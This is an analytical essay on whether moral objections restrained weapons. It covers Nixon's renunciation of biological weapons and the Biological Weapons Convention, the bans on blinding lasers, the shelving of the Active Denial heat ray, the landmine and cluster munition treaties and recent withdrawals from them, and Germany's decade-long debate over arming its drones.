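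Scharre and Lamberth say the United States and the Soviet Union both tacitly refrained from pursuing the neutron bomb. But the United States developed and stockpiled the weapon, and had already fitted a similar warhead to its Sprint anti-missile interceptor in the mid-1970s. The Soviet Union may have held back from production, since its leader, Leonid Brezhnev, said in November 1978 that it had tested a neutron weapon but not manufactured it. However, it had less use for one because it had more tanks than NATO, and its restraint did not stop Reagan from going ahead with production.

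Moral objections delayed complete neutron warheads for European battlefields by about three years and then helped keep them out of Europe. The restraint came from allied voters and governments, so it did not depend on any understanding with Moscow. The result was awkward for people who cared about civilians, because NATO kept its older nuclear warheads in West Germany, and many of those would have done more damage to the towns around them.

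## Which weapons were given up before armies relied on them?

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons, which spread disease among people, animals or crops. Japan had used plague and other diseases against Chinese towns in the Second World War, and the United States had been making biological weapons since then without using them in battle. Governments later gave up two other weapons at an early stage: lasers built to blind soldiers and an American heat ray.

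### Nixon and germ weapons

In April 1969 Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons because he expected criticism of both to grow. The Vietnam War had fuelled this criticism, according to Wampler (2001) in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, was given studies arguing that germ weapons were risky and had little use by Matthew Meselson, a biologist and former Harvard colleague. The American ambassador to the United Nations warned Kissinger that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty without a settled policy, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

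In October the staff of the National Security Council summarised the military case against the weapons. A small quantity of germs could infect hundreds of square miles, but nobody could predict the effects with confidence or confine them to the target. Retaliating with germs would be slow, because a government had to notice the attack, strike back and then wait for the enemy's population to fall ill. In an all-out war, nuclear weapons would probably make germs redundant. The staff concluded that lethal germs had "no clearly defined military utility". Germs that sicken people without usually killing them might help against a poor country that could not hit back, but only if the United States used them first.

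Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep only defensive research. *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reprints the minutes of the 18 November meeting where Nixon heard the arguments. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the stockpile was cheap, at $7 million a year for germs and delivery systems. The factory at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start production in thirty days, but would take two or three years to reactivate if the government closed it. Wheeler warned that without germ weapons, the United States would have to answer a germ attack with massive conventional force or nuclear weapons. But he admitted that the chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and said they would like at least a minimal defensive programme.

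Laird told the meeting that germ weapons had no deterrent value. He also wanted the public to see them as separate from chemical weapons, because people who opposed one tended to oppose the other, and he thought the country needed its chemical arsenal. A week later Nixon renounced all biological warfare, limited research to defence and asked the Pentagon for plans to dispose of its stocks. In February 1970 he did the same for toxins, which are poisons made by living things. The army had 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin.

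Nobody at the November meeting is on record as arguing that spreading disease was wrong. Nixon came closest in his public statement, where he said that germ weapons might cause global epidemics and "impair the health of future generations." His staff had already listed the difficulty of controlling the weapons as a military defect, so we can't tell from his statement whether he feared for humanity or just thought the weapons had no military use.

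The Vietnam protests explain the timing of Nixon's decision better than its content. His order exempted tear gas and herbicides, the chemicals American forces were using in Vietnam, and he kept lethal chemical weapons for retaliation. The public disliked both chemical and biological weapons and often failed to distinguish them, yet Nixon gave up only biological weapons, which his generals could do without. This is about as close as this history comes to a controlled comparison, and it suggests that low military value mattered most.

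But governments rarely cancel a cheap programme only because it has low value. According to the staff summary, keeping a full germ arsenal would do unacceptable political damage, and Laird told Kissinger the evening before the meeting that biological warfare "cannot be supported by anyone." That damage would have come from other people's repugnance at the weapons, and without their objections the stockpile would probably have survived as inexpensive insurance. Nixon also saw something to gain from giving the weapons up. He had Kissinger tell the White House staff that President Johnson could not have achieved this, and he thought it would give "our house liberals something to think about."

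Truman had gone ahead with the hydrogen bomb because the Soviet Union might build one. Nixon gave up germ weapons although his intelligence chief knew very little about what the Soviet Union had. He could do this because he was relying on nuclear weapons to deter a germ attack.

### A treaty without inspectors

Nixon's decision allowed the United States to support a British proposal for a worldwide ban. In 1972 the United States and more than 100 other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins for hostile purposes. Members may keep the quantities they need for vaccines and other peaceful or protective work.

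The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Kissinger's options paper had pointed out early on that the British draft provided for no on-site verification, and reported that nobody in the US government wanted to accept the draft as it stood. The government could accept a weak treaty because it had already decided to give up the weapons whether or not the Soviet Union did.

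The Soviet Union also signed the Biological Weapons Convention, and then greatly expanded its germ programme. It set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, killing at least 66 people, and the government blamed tainted meat. American diplomats questioned Moscow about the outbreak but had no right to inspect the site. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and ordered it to end, though American officials have since accused Russia of continuing offensive work.

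The United States did not fully obey Nixon's ban either. In 1975 a Senate committee found that the CIA had kept 100 grams of anthrax, along with smallpox, botulinum and other agents. Wampler thinks such revelations probably helped to motivate the Soviet programme. They can't have started it, since its expansion was under way before the hearings. But the Soviet government had other grounds for suspicion, because Nixon's order allowed research into offensive uses where defence required it, and a laboratory making a dangerous germ to test a vaccine looks much like one making it for a bomb.

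Scharre and Lamberth count the treaty banning biological weapons among the most successful arms control agreements, arguing that even a partly broken ban can reduce harm. But they also say an agreement must change what states do, and by that test the treaty did poorly with the two superpowers. The United States had given up its biological weapons before the treaty existed, and the Soviet Union continued its programme despite the treaty. The treaty may have had more effect on smaller countries that never started a programme, but many of them might not have wanted one anyway.

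A ban can still burden a country that violates it. The Soviet Union could not threaten anyone with weapons it denied having, so it got little deterrent value from them, and it had to conceal factories and mislead its own citizens about an epidemic. The United States did not go back to making germ weapons even after it learned that the Soviet Union was violating the ban through Biopreparat, whereas the Allies had responded to Germany's breach of the gas rules in 1915 with their own gas attacks within months. However, the treaty would have given Americans no protection if the Soviet Union had chosen to use its germs.

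Governments later spent years negotiating a protocol to add monitoring to the convention. The George W. Bush administration rejected the protocol in 2001, saying that it doubted anyone could verify compliance and that inspections might expose defensive research and commercial secrets.

### Lasers built to blind

The eye focuses light onto the retina, so a laser too weak to burn skin can destroy a person's sight from more than a kilometre away. Surgeons cannot repair a badly burned retina. The victim may not see the beam, because many military lasers use invisible infrared light.

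By 1995 the United States and China had both developed lasers that could blind soldiers. An American company had built the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted laser, and the US Army was preparing to produce it. Its official purpose was to find and disable enemy sights and night-vision equipment, but it could also blind the person using them. The army had already taken two prototypes of a larger laser, Stingray, to the 1991 Gulf War but had not used them. A Chinese state company, Norinco, was offering the ZM-87 laser to foreign buyers, and its sales literature listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes among the weapon's uses.

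Sweden raised the issue of blinding lasers at an international Red Cross conference in 1986. Between 1989 and 1991, the International Committee of the Red Cross held a series of meetings with eye specialists, psychologists, lawyers and military experts. The main legal argument was over unnecessary suffering. Lawyers for the US Army had concluded in 1988 that blinding lasers were lawful, reasoning that a soldier who may kill an enemy may also blind him. The Red Cross replied that most soldiers wounded by ordinary weapons survive and many recover, whereas a laser aimed at the eyes would permanently disable nearly everyone it hit. This was a better comparison, because a bullet often wounds a soldier rather than killing him.

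The nature of the wound probably helped the campaign, because no field hospital could treat it. Watts includes "medical compatibility" among the qualities that affect whether states will regulate a weapon. Armies more readily accept weapons that cause injuries their field hospitals already know how to treat.

Human Rights Watch published details of the American laser weapon programmes in May 1995 and called on the government to stop them. On 1 September the secretary of defense, William Perry, announced that the Pentagon prohibited the use of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently and would support negotiations for a ban. In October the army cancelled the Laser Countermeasure System. On 13 October a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in Vienna adopted the ban as Protocol IV, which entered into force in 1998.

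The Pentagon's reasons for changing its policy in 1995 are harder to establish than Nixon's for changing his in 1969. The campaign had made the programmes embarrassing. But American officers also had reason to fear that others would use cheap blinding lasers against them, since their own pilots and gunners would have been obvious targets and the ZM-87 was already on sale. A ban offered the United States some protection and required it to give up little, provided the ban did not cover other military lasers.

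Protocol IV forbids its members to use or transfer laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if blinding is only one of several combat functions. It defines permanent blindness as an incurable loss of sight that leaves a person with worse than 20/200 vision, roughly the American threshold for legal blindness. The ban covers injuries to the naked eye or to an eye behind ordinary glasses, but not to an eye looking through binoculars or a gunsight. Armies may keep rangefinders, lasers that guide bombs, and dazzlers, which temporarily overwhelm a person's sight. Blinding someone by accident with one of these lasers does not break the ban, but members must take precautions to avoid it. The protocol does not forbid developing or storing blinding lasers.

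Since the protocol permits lasers that attack optical equipment, the Pentagon could probably have argued that the Laser Countermeasure System was legal. The army cancelled it anyway. This suggests that the campaign, or the policy it helped produce, restrained the United States more than the treaty required.

The ban on blinding lasers seems to have held. No army is confirmed to have used a laser designed to blind people permanently since 1995, and Scharre and Lamberth wrote in 2022 that the ban had worked "remarkably well to date". The Lieber Institute credits the clear line that states drew early on, and campaigners against autonomous weapons often cite the ban as a precedent. But armies also had only a modest incentive to use these lasers. A soldier who can aim a laser at someone's eyes can usually shoot that person instead, and a dazzler can stop a driver without blinding him permanently.

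Dazzlers have made it hard to judge whether countries are complying with the protocol. American troops used them at checkpoints in Iraq and sometimes injured their own side. In 2018 the United States complained that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had slightly injured the eyes of two American airmen, and in 2023 the Philippine coast guard said a Chinese ship had temporarily blinded some of its crew. China denied wrongdoing in both cases. Even if the accusations are true, they would not prove a breach, because whether the protocol bans a laser depends on what its designer intended. A beam that dazzles at one distance can blind at another, and nobody has the right to inspect the device.

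### The heat ray that nobody fired

The Active Denial System is a large, truck-mounted American device that aims an invisible beam of radio waves at people, heating their skin to a depth of about 1/64 of an inch. In *I Got Blasted By the Pentagon's Pain Ray*, Ackerman describes standing seven football fields away and feeling as if someone had opened a furnace, until he jumped out of the beam after about two seconds. The Pentagon said in 2012 that 11,000 tests had injured two people. Officials presented the system as a way for soldiers to drive off a threatening crowd without shooting. Pellerin (2012), in *DOD Demonstrates Nonlethal, Directed-energy Prototypes*, describes it as "more persuasive than shouting but less harmful than shooting".

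In April 2003, two days after American troops fired on a crowd in Fallujah, a senior air force scientist told the chairman of the Joint Chiefs that the ray gun would have prevented the tragedy. Marine commanders in Iraq made urgent requests for it in August 2003 and again in 2004, and officers there were still asking in December 2006. The Pentagon refused mainly because people might see the device as an instrument of torture, according to *Use of ray gun denied in Iraq amid torture concerns*, a 2007 Associated Press report in the Lawrence Journal-World based on internal military correspondence. Military lawyers had already found the device lawful. Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch objected that the tests and legal reviews were secret, so outsiders could not check them.

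The report links this caution to the scandal over Abu Ghraib, the prison where American soldiers had abused Iraqi detainees. But photographs of the abuse became public only in April 2004, so they cannot explain why the first requests failed. Officials also cited cost and engineering problems. According to Buch and Mitchell's *The Active Denial System*, the system was still experimental until 2007, and the Pentagon did not judge a version ready for deployment until 2008. In 2003 the Pentagon probably did not have a reliable machine to send, though fear of a torture scandal may well have been the main reason for the later refusals.

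The army finally took the Active Denial System to Afghanistan in 2010 but sent it home within weeks without using it. Ackerman reports that General Stanley McChrystal, the American commander, thought it would help Taliban propaganda, because the Taliban could say that Americans were microwaving Afghans, giving them cancer and making them sterile. GrogNews' *Active Denial System Withdrawn From Afghanistan* (2010) quotes a military spokesman who said at the time that commanders had not approved an operational need for it. The two accounts are compatible, because a commander who expected the weapon to turn the population against him would see no operational need for it.

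Buch and Mitchell argue that the real obstacles were political and psychological. The beam is silent and invisible, causes severe pain and leaves no mark, so a guard could torture someone with it and deny it. Human rights groups also worried that soldiers would use it more readily than a gun because it was not supposed to kill. People already fear radiation, and Buch and Mitchell think that Afghans might have blamed later illnesses on the beam. Their argument fits McChrystal's decision, but it understates the engineering problems. Ackerman learned that the system took sixteen hours to start from cold. Keeping it running burned large amounts of fuel, and rain, snow and dust weakened the beam. Engadget's *Raytheon's pain gun finally gets deployed in Afghanistan* (2010) also mentions years of technical and safety problems.

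None of the American services wanted to buy the heat ray in 2012. The Week's *The U.S. military has pain rays and stun guns* cites a 2009 finding by congressional investigators that troops in Iraq and Afghanistan had rarely used technology from the Pentagon's non-lethal weapons programme. This makes it less likely that horror at the heat ray in particular fully explains why the services didn't want it. If they had badly wanted it, they would probably have paid for a better version.

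Moral and public-relations worries therefore seem to have caused the active denial system's withdrawal from Afghanistan and delayed it in Iraq, while practical faults kept anyone from pushing hard to bring it back. Some of those worries were ethical objections in the ordinary sense, such as the fear of torture. McChrystal feared that the Taliban would spread false claims about cancer and sterility, which is a weaker example of moral restraint. The army was still developing an active denial system five years later, according to *New Technology Offers Urban Ops Advantage* (Lagasca, LeVine and Long, 2015).

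### What each state gave up

Nixon gave up a small arsenal of biological weapons that his generals ranked below their chemical weapons. Both the United States and the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons as a deterrent, which made biological weapons easier to give up, yet the Soviet Union put an enormous secret effort into them. Nixon's advisers had judged biological weapons nearly useless, but Soviet planners evidently disagreed.

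The United States gave up a blinding laser that was close to production, and China gave up one it was already trying to sell. Both kept their rifles, dazzlers and all the lasers they used to guide weapons or measure distances. They lost the ability to blind people on purpose, which had limited military value.

No other non-lethal weapon had nearly the heat ray's range, so without it, a guard facing a suspicious stranger several hundred yards away could only wait or shoot. If the heat ray had worked as promised, the United States would have given up more by not deploying it than by signing Protocol IV, and Iraqi and Afghan civilians might have suffered much of the resulting harm.

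## What did the landmine and cluster munition bans change?

The campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions tested whether ethical objections could make armies give up weapons that soldiers already used and valued. Germ weapons and blinding lasers, by contrast, had never become part of the way armies ordinarily fought.

An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it, touches it or comes close. Armies lay these mines to slow infantry, to protect positions they have too few soldiers to guard, and to stop enemy engineers from removing larger anti-tank mines. A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs, called submunitions, over a wide area. Against troops in the open, one cluster shell can be as effective as several ordinary shells.

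The main objection to both weapons is that they do not distinguish between civilians and soldiers. A mine can kill anyone who triggers it, and it stays in the ground after the war. Many submunitions fail to explode on landing and then effectively become mines. In Laos, they still kill farmers and children more than fifty years after American bombing stopped, according to Mines Action Canada (2026).

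### Leaving the consensus talks

Six aid and human rights organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Governments addressed the problem under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but by May 1996 they had reached consensus only on restrictions. Anti-personnel mines had to contain enough metal for a detector to find them. They also had to destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time, unless the army laid them in a marked and guarded field. The campaigners wanted a ban and thought these rules would encourage armies to buy newer mines.

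In October 1996 Canada hosted a meeting of governments that favoured a ban on landmines. On the last day its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting them back to Ottawa to sign a treaty before the end of 1997. Austria wrote the first drafts, and governments negotiated the final text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that let a two-thirds majority settle any dispute. The United States joined late and asked for several changes, including an exception for Korea and an easier way for a country at war to withdraw. The other governments refused, and President Clinton did not sign. China, India and Russia also stayed out, but 122 governments signed the treaty that December.

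The campaign also argued that mines had little military value. In 1996 the International Committee of the Red Cross published a study of 26 conflicts since 1940, which found no case where anti-personnel mines had played a major part in the outcome. Fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who led the coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War, told Clinton that a ban would be militarily responsible. These arguments made it easier for defence ministries to agree, especially in countries that did not expect an invasion.

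Norway used the same method for cluster munitions. Israel had scattered huge numbers of submunitions over southern Lebanon in the last days of its 2006 war with Hezbollah, and CCW members failed to agree that November to negotiate a ban. Norway invited willing governments to Oslo in February 2007, and 107 of them adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008. The same four military powers did not join. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have since proposed the same approach.

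Leaving the CCW allowed middle-sized states to write complete bans, but the bans would bind only the countries that wanted them.

### What the definitions allowed

The Mine Ban Treaty covers mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person", as quoted in *Understanding landmines*, a guide from FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group in Washington. Armies may therefore keep anti-tank mines, even ones with a device that sets them off when somebody tries to lift them. They may also keep the Claymore, which sprays steel balls, if a soldier watches the target and fires it by hand, but attaching it to a tripwire is illegal.

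The cluster convention bans munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each, but exempts a few advanced designs. An exempt munition must contain fewer than ten submunitions, each weighing more than four kilograms and able to detect and attack a single target. Each submunition must also have an electronic self-destruct mechanism and be able to deactivate itself. The German SMArt 155 shell and the French-Swedish Bonus shell meet these conditions. Each shell releases two submunitions, which scan the ground as they fall and fire at any vehicle they detect.

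Such a submunition comes close to autonomous targeting, because no person approves the particular vehicle it hits. The negotiators of 2008 counted its ability to find a target in its favour, because a weapon that attacks one vehicle is less likely to kill bystanders than one that covers a whole field. This precise rule favoured weapons that leave fewer unexploded bombs behind, though they are far more expensive. It did not encourage worse designs, the danger Captain Crozier had seen in 1899.

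The convention also lets members fight alongside countries that use cluster munitions. America's allies could therefore join without giving up joint operations.

### Stocks, users and casualties

Researchers working for the two campaigns publish a yearly report on each weapon. They want the bans to succeed, but they record a great deal of bad news. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) covers the newest report on mines, and Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025) details stocks and producers. Mines Action Canada summarises the 2026 report on cluster munitions.

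| | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty members | 162 (ABC News) | 112 (Mines Action Canada) |
| Stocks destroyed by members | More than 55 million mines (Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor) | 1.49 million munitions, containing 179 million submunitions (Mines Action Canada) |
| Countries that produce them or reserve the right to | 12 in 2025 (Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor) | 18 (Mines Action Canada) |
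| Governments that recently used them | Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia, Ukraine (ABC News) | Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand, Ukraine (Mines Action Canada) |
| People killed or injured in 2025 | 6,929, including victims of other unexploded munitions (ABC News) | 1,063 (Mines Action Canada) |

The destroyed stockpiles are the best evidence that armies gave up weapons because of the treaties. Many governments that signed had never owned the weapons, but 94 members of the mine treaty finished destroying their stockpiled mines, and 42 members of the cluster convention finished destroying their declared cluster munitions. Britain fired cluster shells in Iraq in 2003 and had none left ten years later. Some of the destroyed weapons were old and would soon have needed replacing, but a government that only wanted to save money could have left them in storage.

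Members of the cluster convention also appear to have kept their promise in wartime. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) reports no confirmed use by any member since governments adopted the text in 2008. Members of the mine treaty have a more mixed record. Ukraine has used mines while a member, and in July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia of laying them along their disputed border, which Cambodia denied. Greece still has mines it should have destroyed by 2008.

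The mine ban also seems to have affected countries outside it. Of the more than 50 countries that once produced anti-personnel mines, 41 had stopped by 2020, according to Amnesty International USA. One of them was the United States, which has not joined the ban. By contrast, there is recent evidence of new cluster munition production in nine countries, including Poland and Romania.

Casualty counts are a poor measure of either treaty's effect. Recorded annual casualties from mines and other unexploded munitions fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013 and have since roughly doubled, but they include people who step on mines from wars that ended long ago. Casualties in Syria rose by more than half in 2025, largely because civilians were returning home after the fall of the Assad government. Armed groups also make their own mines, which governments cannot prevent by signing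 a treaty. These improvised mines caused 2,077 recorded casualties in 2024, compared with 1,540 from factory-made anti-personnel mines.

Cluster munition casualties follow current fighting more closely. Attacks caused 946 of the 1,063 casualties in 2025, and at least 927 of the 1,063 were in Ukraine. Humanity & Inclusion (2026) calls the 2025 total the second-highest on record. Neither Russia nor Ukraine belongs to the convention, so the Ukrainian figure shows how little the ban protects people in a war between non-members.

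### American policy since the 1990s

The United States never joined the mine treaty but followed much of it for decades. It last used anti-personnel mines on a large scale in the 1991 Gulf War, and after that used only a single munition, in Afghanistan in 2002. It stopped exporting mines in 1992 and has not made any since 1997, although it still had just over three million in 2014, as Just Security reported.

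The United States changed its declared landmine policy much more often than its practice. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, counts seven policy statements since 1996. President Clinton hoped to join the treaty by 2006 if the Pentagon could find alternatives to mines. President George W. Bush dropped that goal in 2004 but decided to phase out mines that stay live indefinitely. In 2014 President Obama made it policy not to produce mines and promised not to use them outside the Korean Peninsula, according to DVIDS's *Hagel Supports Changes to U.S. Policy on Landmines* (2014).

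President Trump cancelled the Korean limit in 2020 because, the White House said, it could put American troops at "a severe disadvantage". His new policy let commanders use mines anywhere if the mines could destroy or deactivate themselves. President Biden restored the limit in 2022. On 2 December 2025 Trump's defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, rescinded Biden's policy and ordered officials to recommend a new one within 90 days. In his memo, described in the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*, he called mines a "force multiplier" and sought to lift the geographic limits. The United States now has no general ban on using mines, but it must still obey the CCW rules that require scattered mines to destroy themselves.

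American policy on cluster munitions has been looser. In 2008 the Pentagon said that after 2018 it would use only types that left no more than 1 per cent of their submunitions unexploded. It dropped the deadline in 2017 because it did not have enough replacements. Even so, the only known American use since the 2003 invasion of Iraq was a strike in Yemen in 2009. In September 2025 the Pentagon signed a three-year contract with Israel for new cluster munitions.

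The stigma probably contributed to this restraint, since every other NATO member had joined the mine treaty by 2020 and an American commander who laid mines would have embarrassed those allies. But the United States was also mostly fighting insurgents or advancing quickly with control of the air, and mines are mainly useful for defending ground against a large army. Obama made his one exception for Korea, where the United States did expect to have to defend ground that way. The American record is therefore good evidence that objections narrowed the use of mines, but it gives little reason to think they would have stopped a president who badly needed them.

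### The war in Ukraine

Russia has laid anti-personnel mines widely in Ukraine since February 2022. In UNOG Newsroom's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025), a researcher reports that the two sides are using at least thirteen types and that Russian forces have also dropped mines from drones. Russian minefields held up Ukraine's counter-offensive in the summer of 2023. Anti-tank mines caused much of the delay, but the anti-personnel mines among them made it dangerous for engineers to clear a path on foot. This made the old argument that anti-personnel mines have little military value harder to defend.

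In July 2023 Biden agreed to send Ukraine cluster munitions, saying the country was running out of ammunition. Particle.news' *New Monitor Report Finds Over 1,200 Civilian Casualties From Cluster Munitions* counts at least seven American transfers by October 2024. American officials stressed that few of the submunitions would fail to explode, and Ukraine promised not to use them in towns and to record where it fired them. Human Rights Watch reported in September 2026 that the United States and Turkey had disclosed plans to send more.

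In November 2024 Biden also approved anti-personnel mines for Ukraine, an exception to his own policy. Lloyd Austin, then the defence secretary, said the Ukrainians "have a need for things that can help slow down" the Russian advance (quoted in Mutalov, 2024, *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*). A second batch followed twelve days later. Officials said the mines ran on batteries and would go dead within weeks, and that Ukraine had agreed not to lay them where civilians lived.

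Ukraine was still a member of the mine treaty. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on leaving it in June 2025, and his government argued that the treaty gave an advantage to Russia, which had never accepted it. But withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing member is fighting a war, so in July Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty, which the text does not provide for. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reports that the other members rejected the suspension at a meeting in Geneva that December. They could do little more than call on Ukraine to remain engaged.

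### The withdrawals

Lithuania was the first country to leave either treaty. Its parliament voted in July 2024 to quit the cluster convention, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. Its government argued that it could not safely renounce a weapon that Russia was using.

Less than two weeks later, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine treaty too. They said the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that they wanted to show they would use every necessary means of defence. Finland announced in April that it intended to leave as well. All five promised to keep obeying the rest of the laws of war. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026.

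Among these governments, Poland intends to buy nearly 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, and Finland plans to produce one million from 2028, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), which cites the charity Norwegian People's Aid. The charity's head, Raymond Johansen, objects that such mines have very limited use in modern war and harm almost nobody but civilians. The Polish and Finnish armies evidently think the mines are useful, and they have more reason than he does to fear a Russian attack.

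The remaining members of the cluster convention held a review conference in Vientiane, Laos, in September 2026. KPL's *Laos Finalises Preparations for 3rd Review Conference of Convention on Cluster Munitions* lists the three documents they expected to adopt: a review of progress, a plan of action for 2027–2032, and a political declaration reaffirming the convention. The conference had no authority over the governments confirmed as recent users of cluster munitions, because none of them belongs to the convention.

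### Did the bans hold only while members felt safe?

All five countries that left the mine treaty border Russia. Finland and Poland did not join until 2012, when a Russian invasion seemed unlikely, and they left after Russia invaded Ukraine. Ukraine began using mines before it tried to suspend the treaty. These cases suggest that most other members have kept their promise because they have had no reason to break it.

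Campaigners can answer that 161 of the mine treaty's 166 members stayed. Norway stayed even though it also borders Russia, and Lebanon joined in 2026 during an armed conflict. These are useful counterexamples, but neither country gave up as much as Finland would have by staying. Norway's border with Russia is short and in the Arctic, and Lebanon has suffered for decades from mines and submunitions that other armies left on its land. The cluster convention has lost only Lithuania, but Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland never joined it, so it had fewer members exposed to Russia to lose.

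The trouble that governments took over these weapons is better evidence for the stigma. Biden talked about batteries and civilians when he sent Ukraine mines, though he could have said nothing. Ukraine and the five withdrawing countries gave notice and accepted public criticism, when Ukraine could have quietly ignored the treaty and the five could have built up secret stocks, as the Soviet Union did with germ weapons. But the stigma has had no visible effect on Russia or Myanmar, and it did not keep mines or cluster munitions from Ukraine once its allies thought it needed them.

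Fear of invasion therefore explains which countries left, while the stigma mostly affected how they left. The bans have so far led most members to give up these weapons and have narrowed American use of them, but they have not affected Russian use. For Finland and Poland, the effect will probably be a delay. Finland finished destroying about a million mines in 2015, and if it starts production in 2028 as planned, its army will have gone without them for thirteen years of peace.

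## Did objections delay armed drones?

No treaty bans armed drones, so people who objected to them had to persuade each government separately. The United States first fired missiles from a drone in combat in Afghanistan in October 2001. Germany had troops in the same war from early 2002, but it did not agree to arm its drones until April 2022.

### Germany's ten-year debate

In August 2012 the German defence minister, Thomas de Maizière, argued publicly for armed drones and said a weapon was ethically neutral in itself. His ministry had already asked the United States about buying armed Reaper drones. But he put off the decision until after the September 2013 election. The Social Democrats (SPD), the main centre-left party, had started a dispute over drones before the election, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021). De Maizière was also in trouble over Euro Hawk, an unarmed reconnaissance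 drone. His ministry had cancelled the project in May 2013, after spending more than €500 million, because it doubted that regulators would let the drone fly in ordinary airspace.

The SPD then joined Chancellor Angela Merkel's conservatives in government, and their coalition agreement promised a thorough legal and ethical examination before Germany bought any armed drone. In January 2016 the next defence minister, Ursula von der Leyen, chose to lease the Heron TP, an Israeli drone that can carry missiles. The maker of the Reaper challenged her choice in court. A Düsseldorf court removed that obstacle on 31 May 2017, according to a government answer to parliament, *Geplante Bewaffnung der in Israel stationierten deutschen Kampfdrohnen* (Bundesregierung, 2017). The SPD then held up the lease until after that year's election. In June 2018 the budget committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament,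 approved the lease (*German MPs approve leasing arms-capable drones*, DW, 2018), but without any weapons.

Under a new coalition agreement, parliament would decide on the weapons only after a detailed legal and ethical assessment. The defence ministry (BMVg) held a series of public debates and summarised them in its *Bericht des Bundesministeriums der Verteidigung an den Deutschen Bundestag* (July 2020). Critics argued that drones lowered the risk to German soldiers but raised it for bystanders. They said that a pilot who was in no danger might be more willing to fire. They pointed to the civilians killed in other countries' drone strikes and warned that such deaths could radicalise the survivors. They also asked whether armed drones were a step towards letting algorithms decide when to use force, which they considered ethically unacceptable.

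The ministry replied that armed drones would protect German troops. On 31 August 2019, an unarmed German drone watched the Taliban set up rockets near the German camp at Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan. The Taliban fired eight, and four landed inside the camp. Nobody was hurt because the drone's crew had given a warning, but the ministry argued that an armed drone could have destroyed the launchers. Drone crews said they were "condemned to watch" when their comrades were ambushed. Fighter jets could help, but they took time to arrive.

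The ministry also offered concessions. German pilots would work from camps in the country where the drones were flying, not from thousands of miles away, and parliament would have to approve the use of armed drones. RUSI's *The Latecomer* describes these as answers to the SPD's concerns. Basing pilots in the country answered the complaint about distance fairly well, though a pilot inside a guarded camp is still much safer than a soldier on patrol. On autonomy, the ministry said that a human would always decide whether to fire. It is harder to settle whether drones make commanders more willing to use force. In 2009, a German colonel at Kunduz who had no armed drones called in American jets to bomb two stolen fuel tankers, and the strike killed dozens of civilians.

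By October 2020 the SPD seemed ready to agree, and its defence spokesman, Fritz Felgentreu, had asked the ministry to draft the resolution. But he had misjudged his party, according to *Armed drones* (2020). Members published an open letter, two state party conferences voted against arming the drones, and two veterans of the American drone programme wrote to the party's members of parliament. In December the party's co-leader, Norbert Walter-Borjans, came out against the plan. He said that the line between defending soldiers' lives and "killing with a joystick" was extremely thin, and that parliament had not debated the plan enough. DW's *No armed drones for the German army — for now* reports that his claim about the lack of debate baffled politicians on both sides, who had been debating the issue for years.

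Mottern (2020), one of the campaigners, celebrated the refusal as a victory, "at least for now", in *Activists and Parliamentarians Join Together*. The Carnegie Endowment was more cynical, arguing that the SPD was polling badly before another election and wanted to stop its voters from leaving for the Left party, which firmly opposed armed drones. Even if that was the leadership's real motive, the ethical objection still influenced the decision through those voters.

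In April 2022, six weeks after Russia's full invasion of Ukraine, committees of the Bundestag approved 140 missiles for the Heron TP, 60 of them for training. The defence ministry told them the invasion had made the weapons absolutely necessary, according to AFP's *Germany to get weaponised drones for the first time* (2022). But the invasion cannot be the whole explanation, because the SPD had already changed its position. It won the election of September 2021 and formed a government with the Greens and the liberal FDP, which favoured armed drones. Coalition bargaining had helped the objectors for eight years, but the new coalition's agreement that November, three months before the invasion, accepted arming the Heron TP under strict conditions.

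### How long was the delay?

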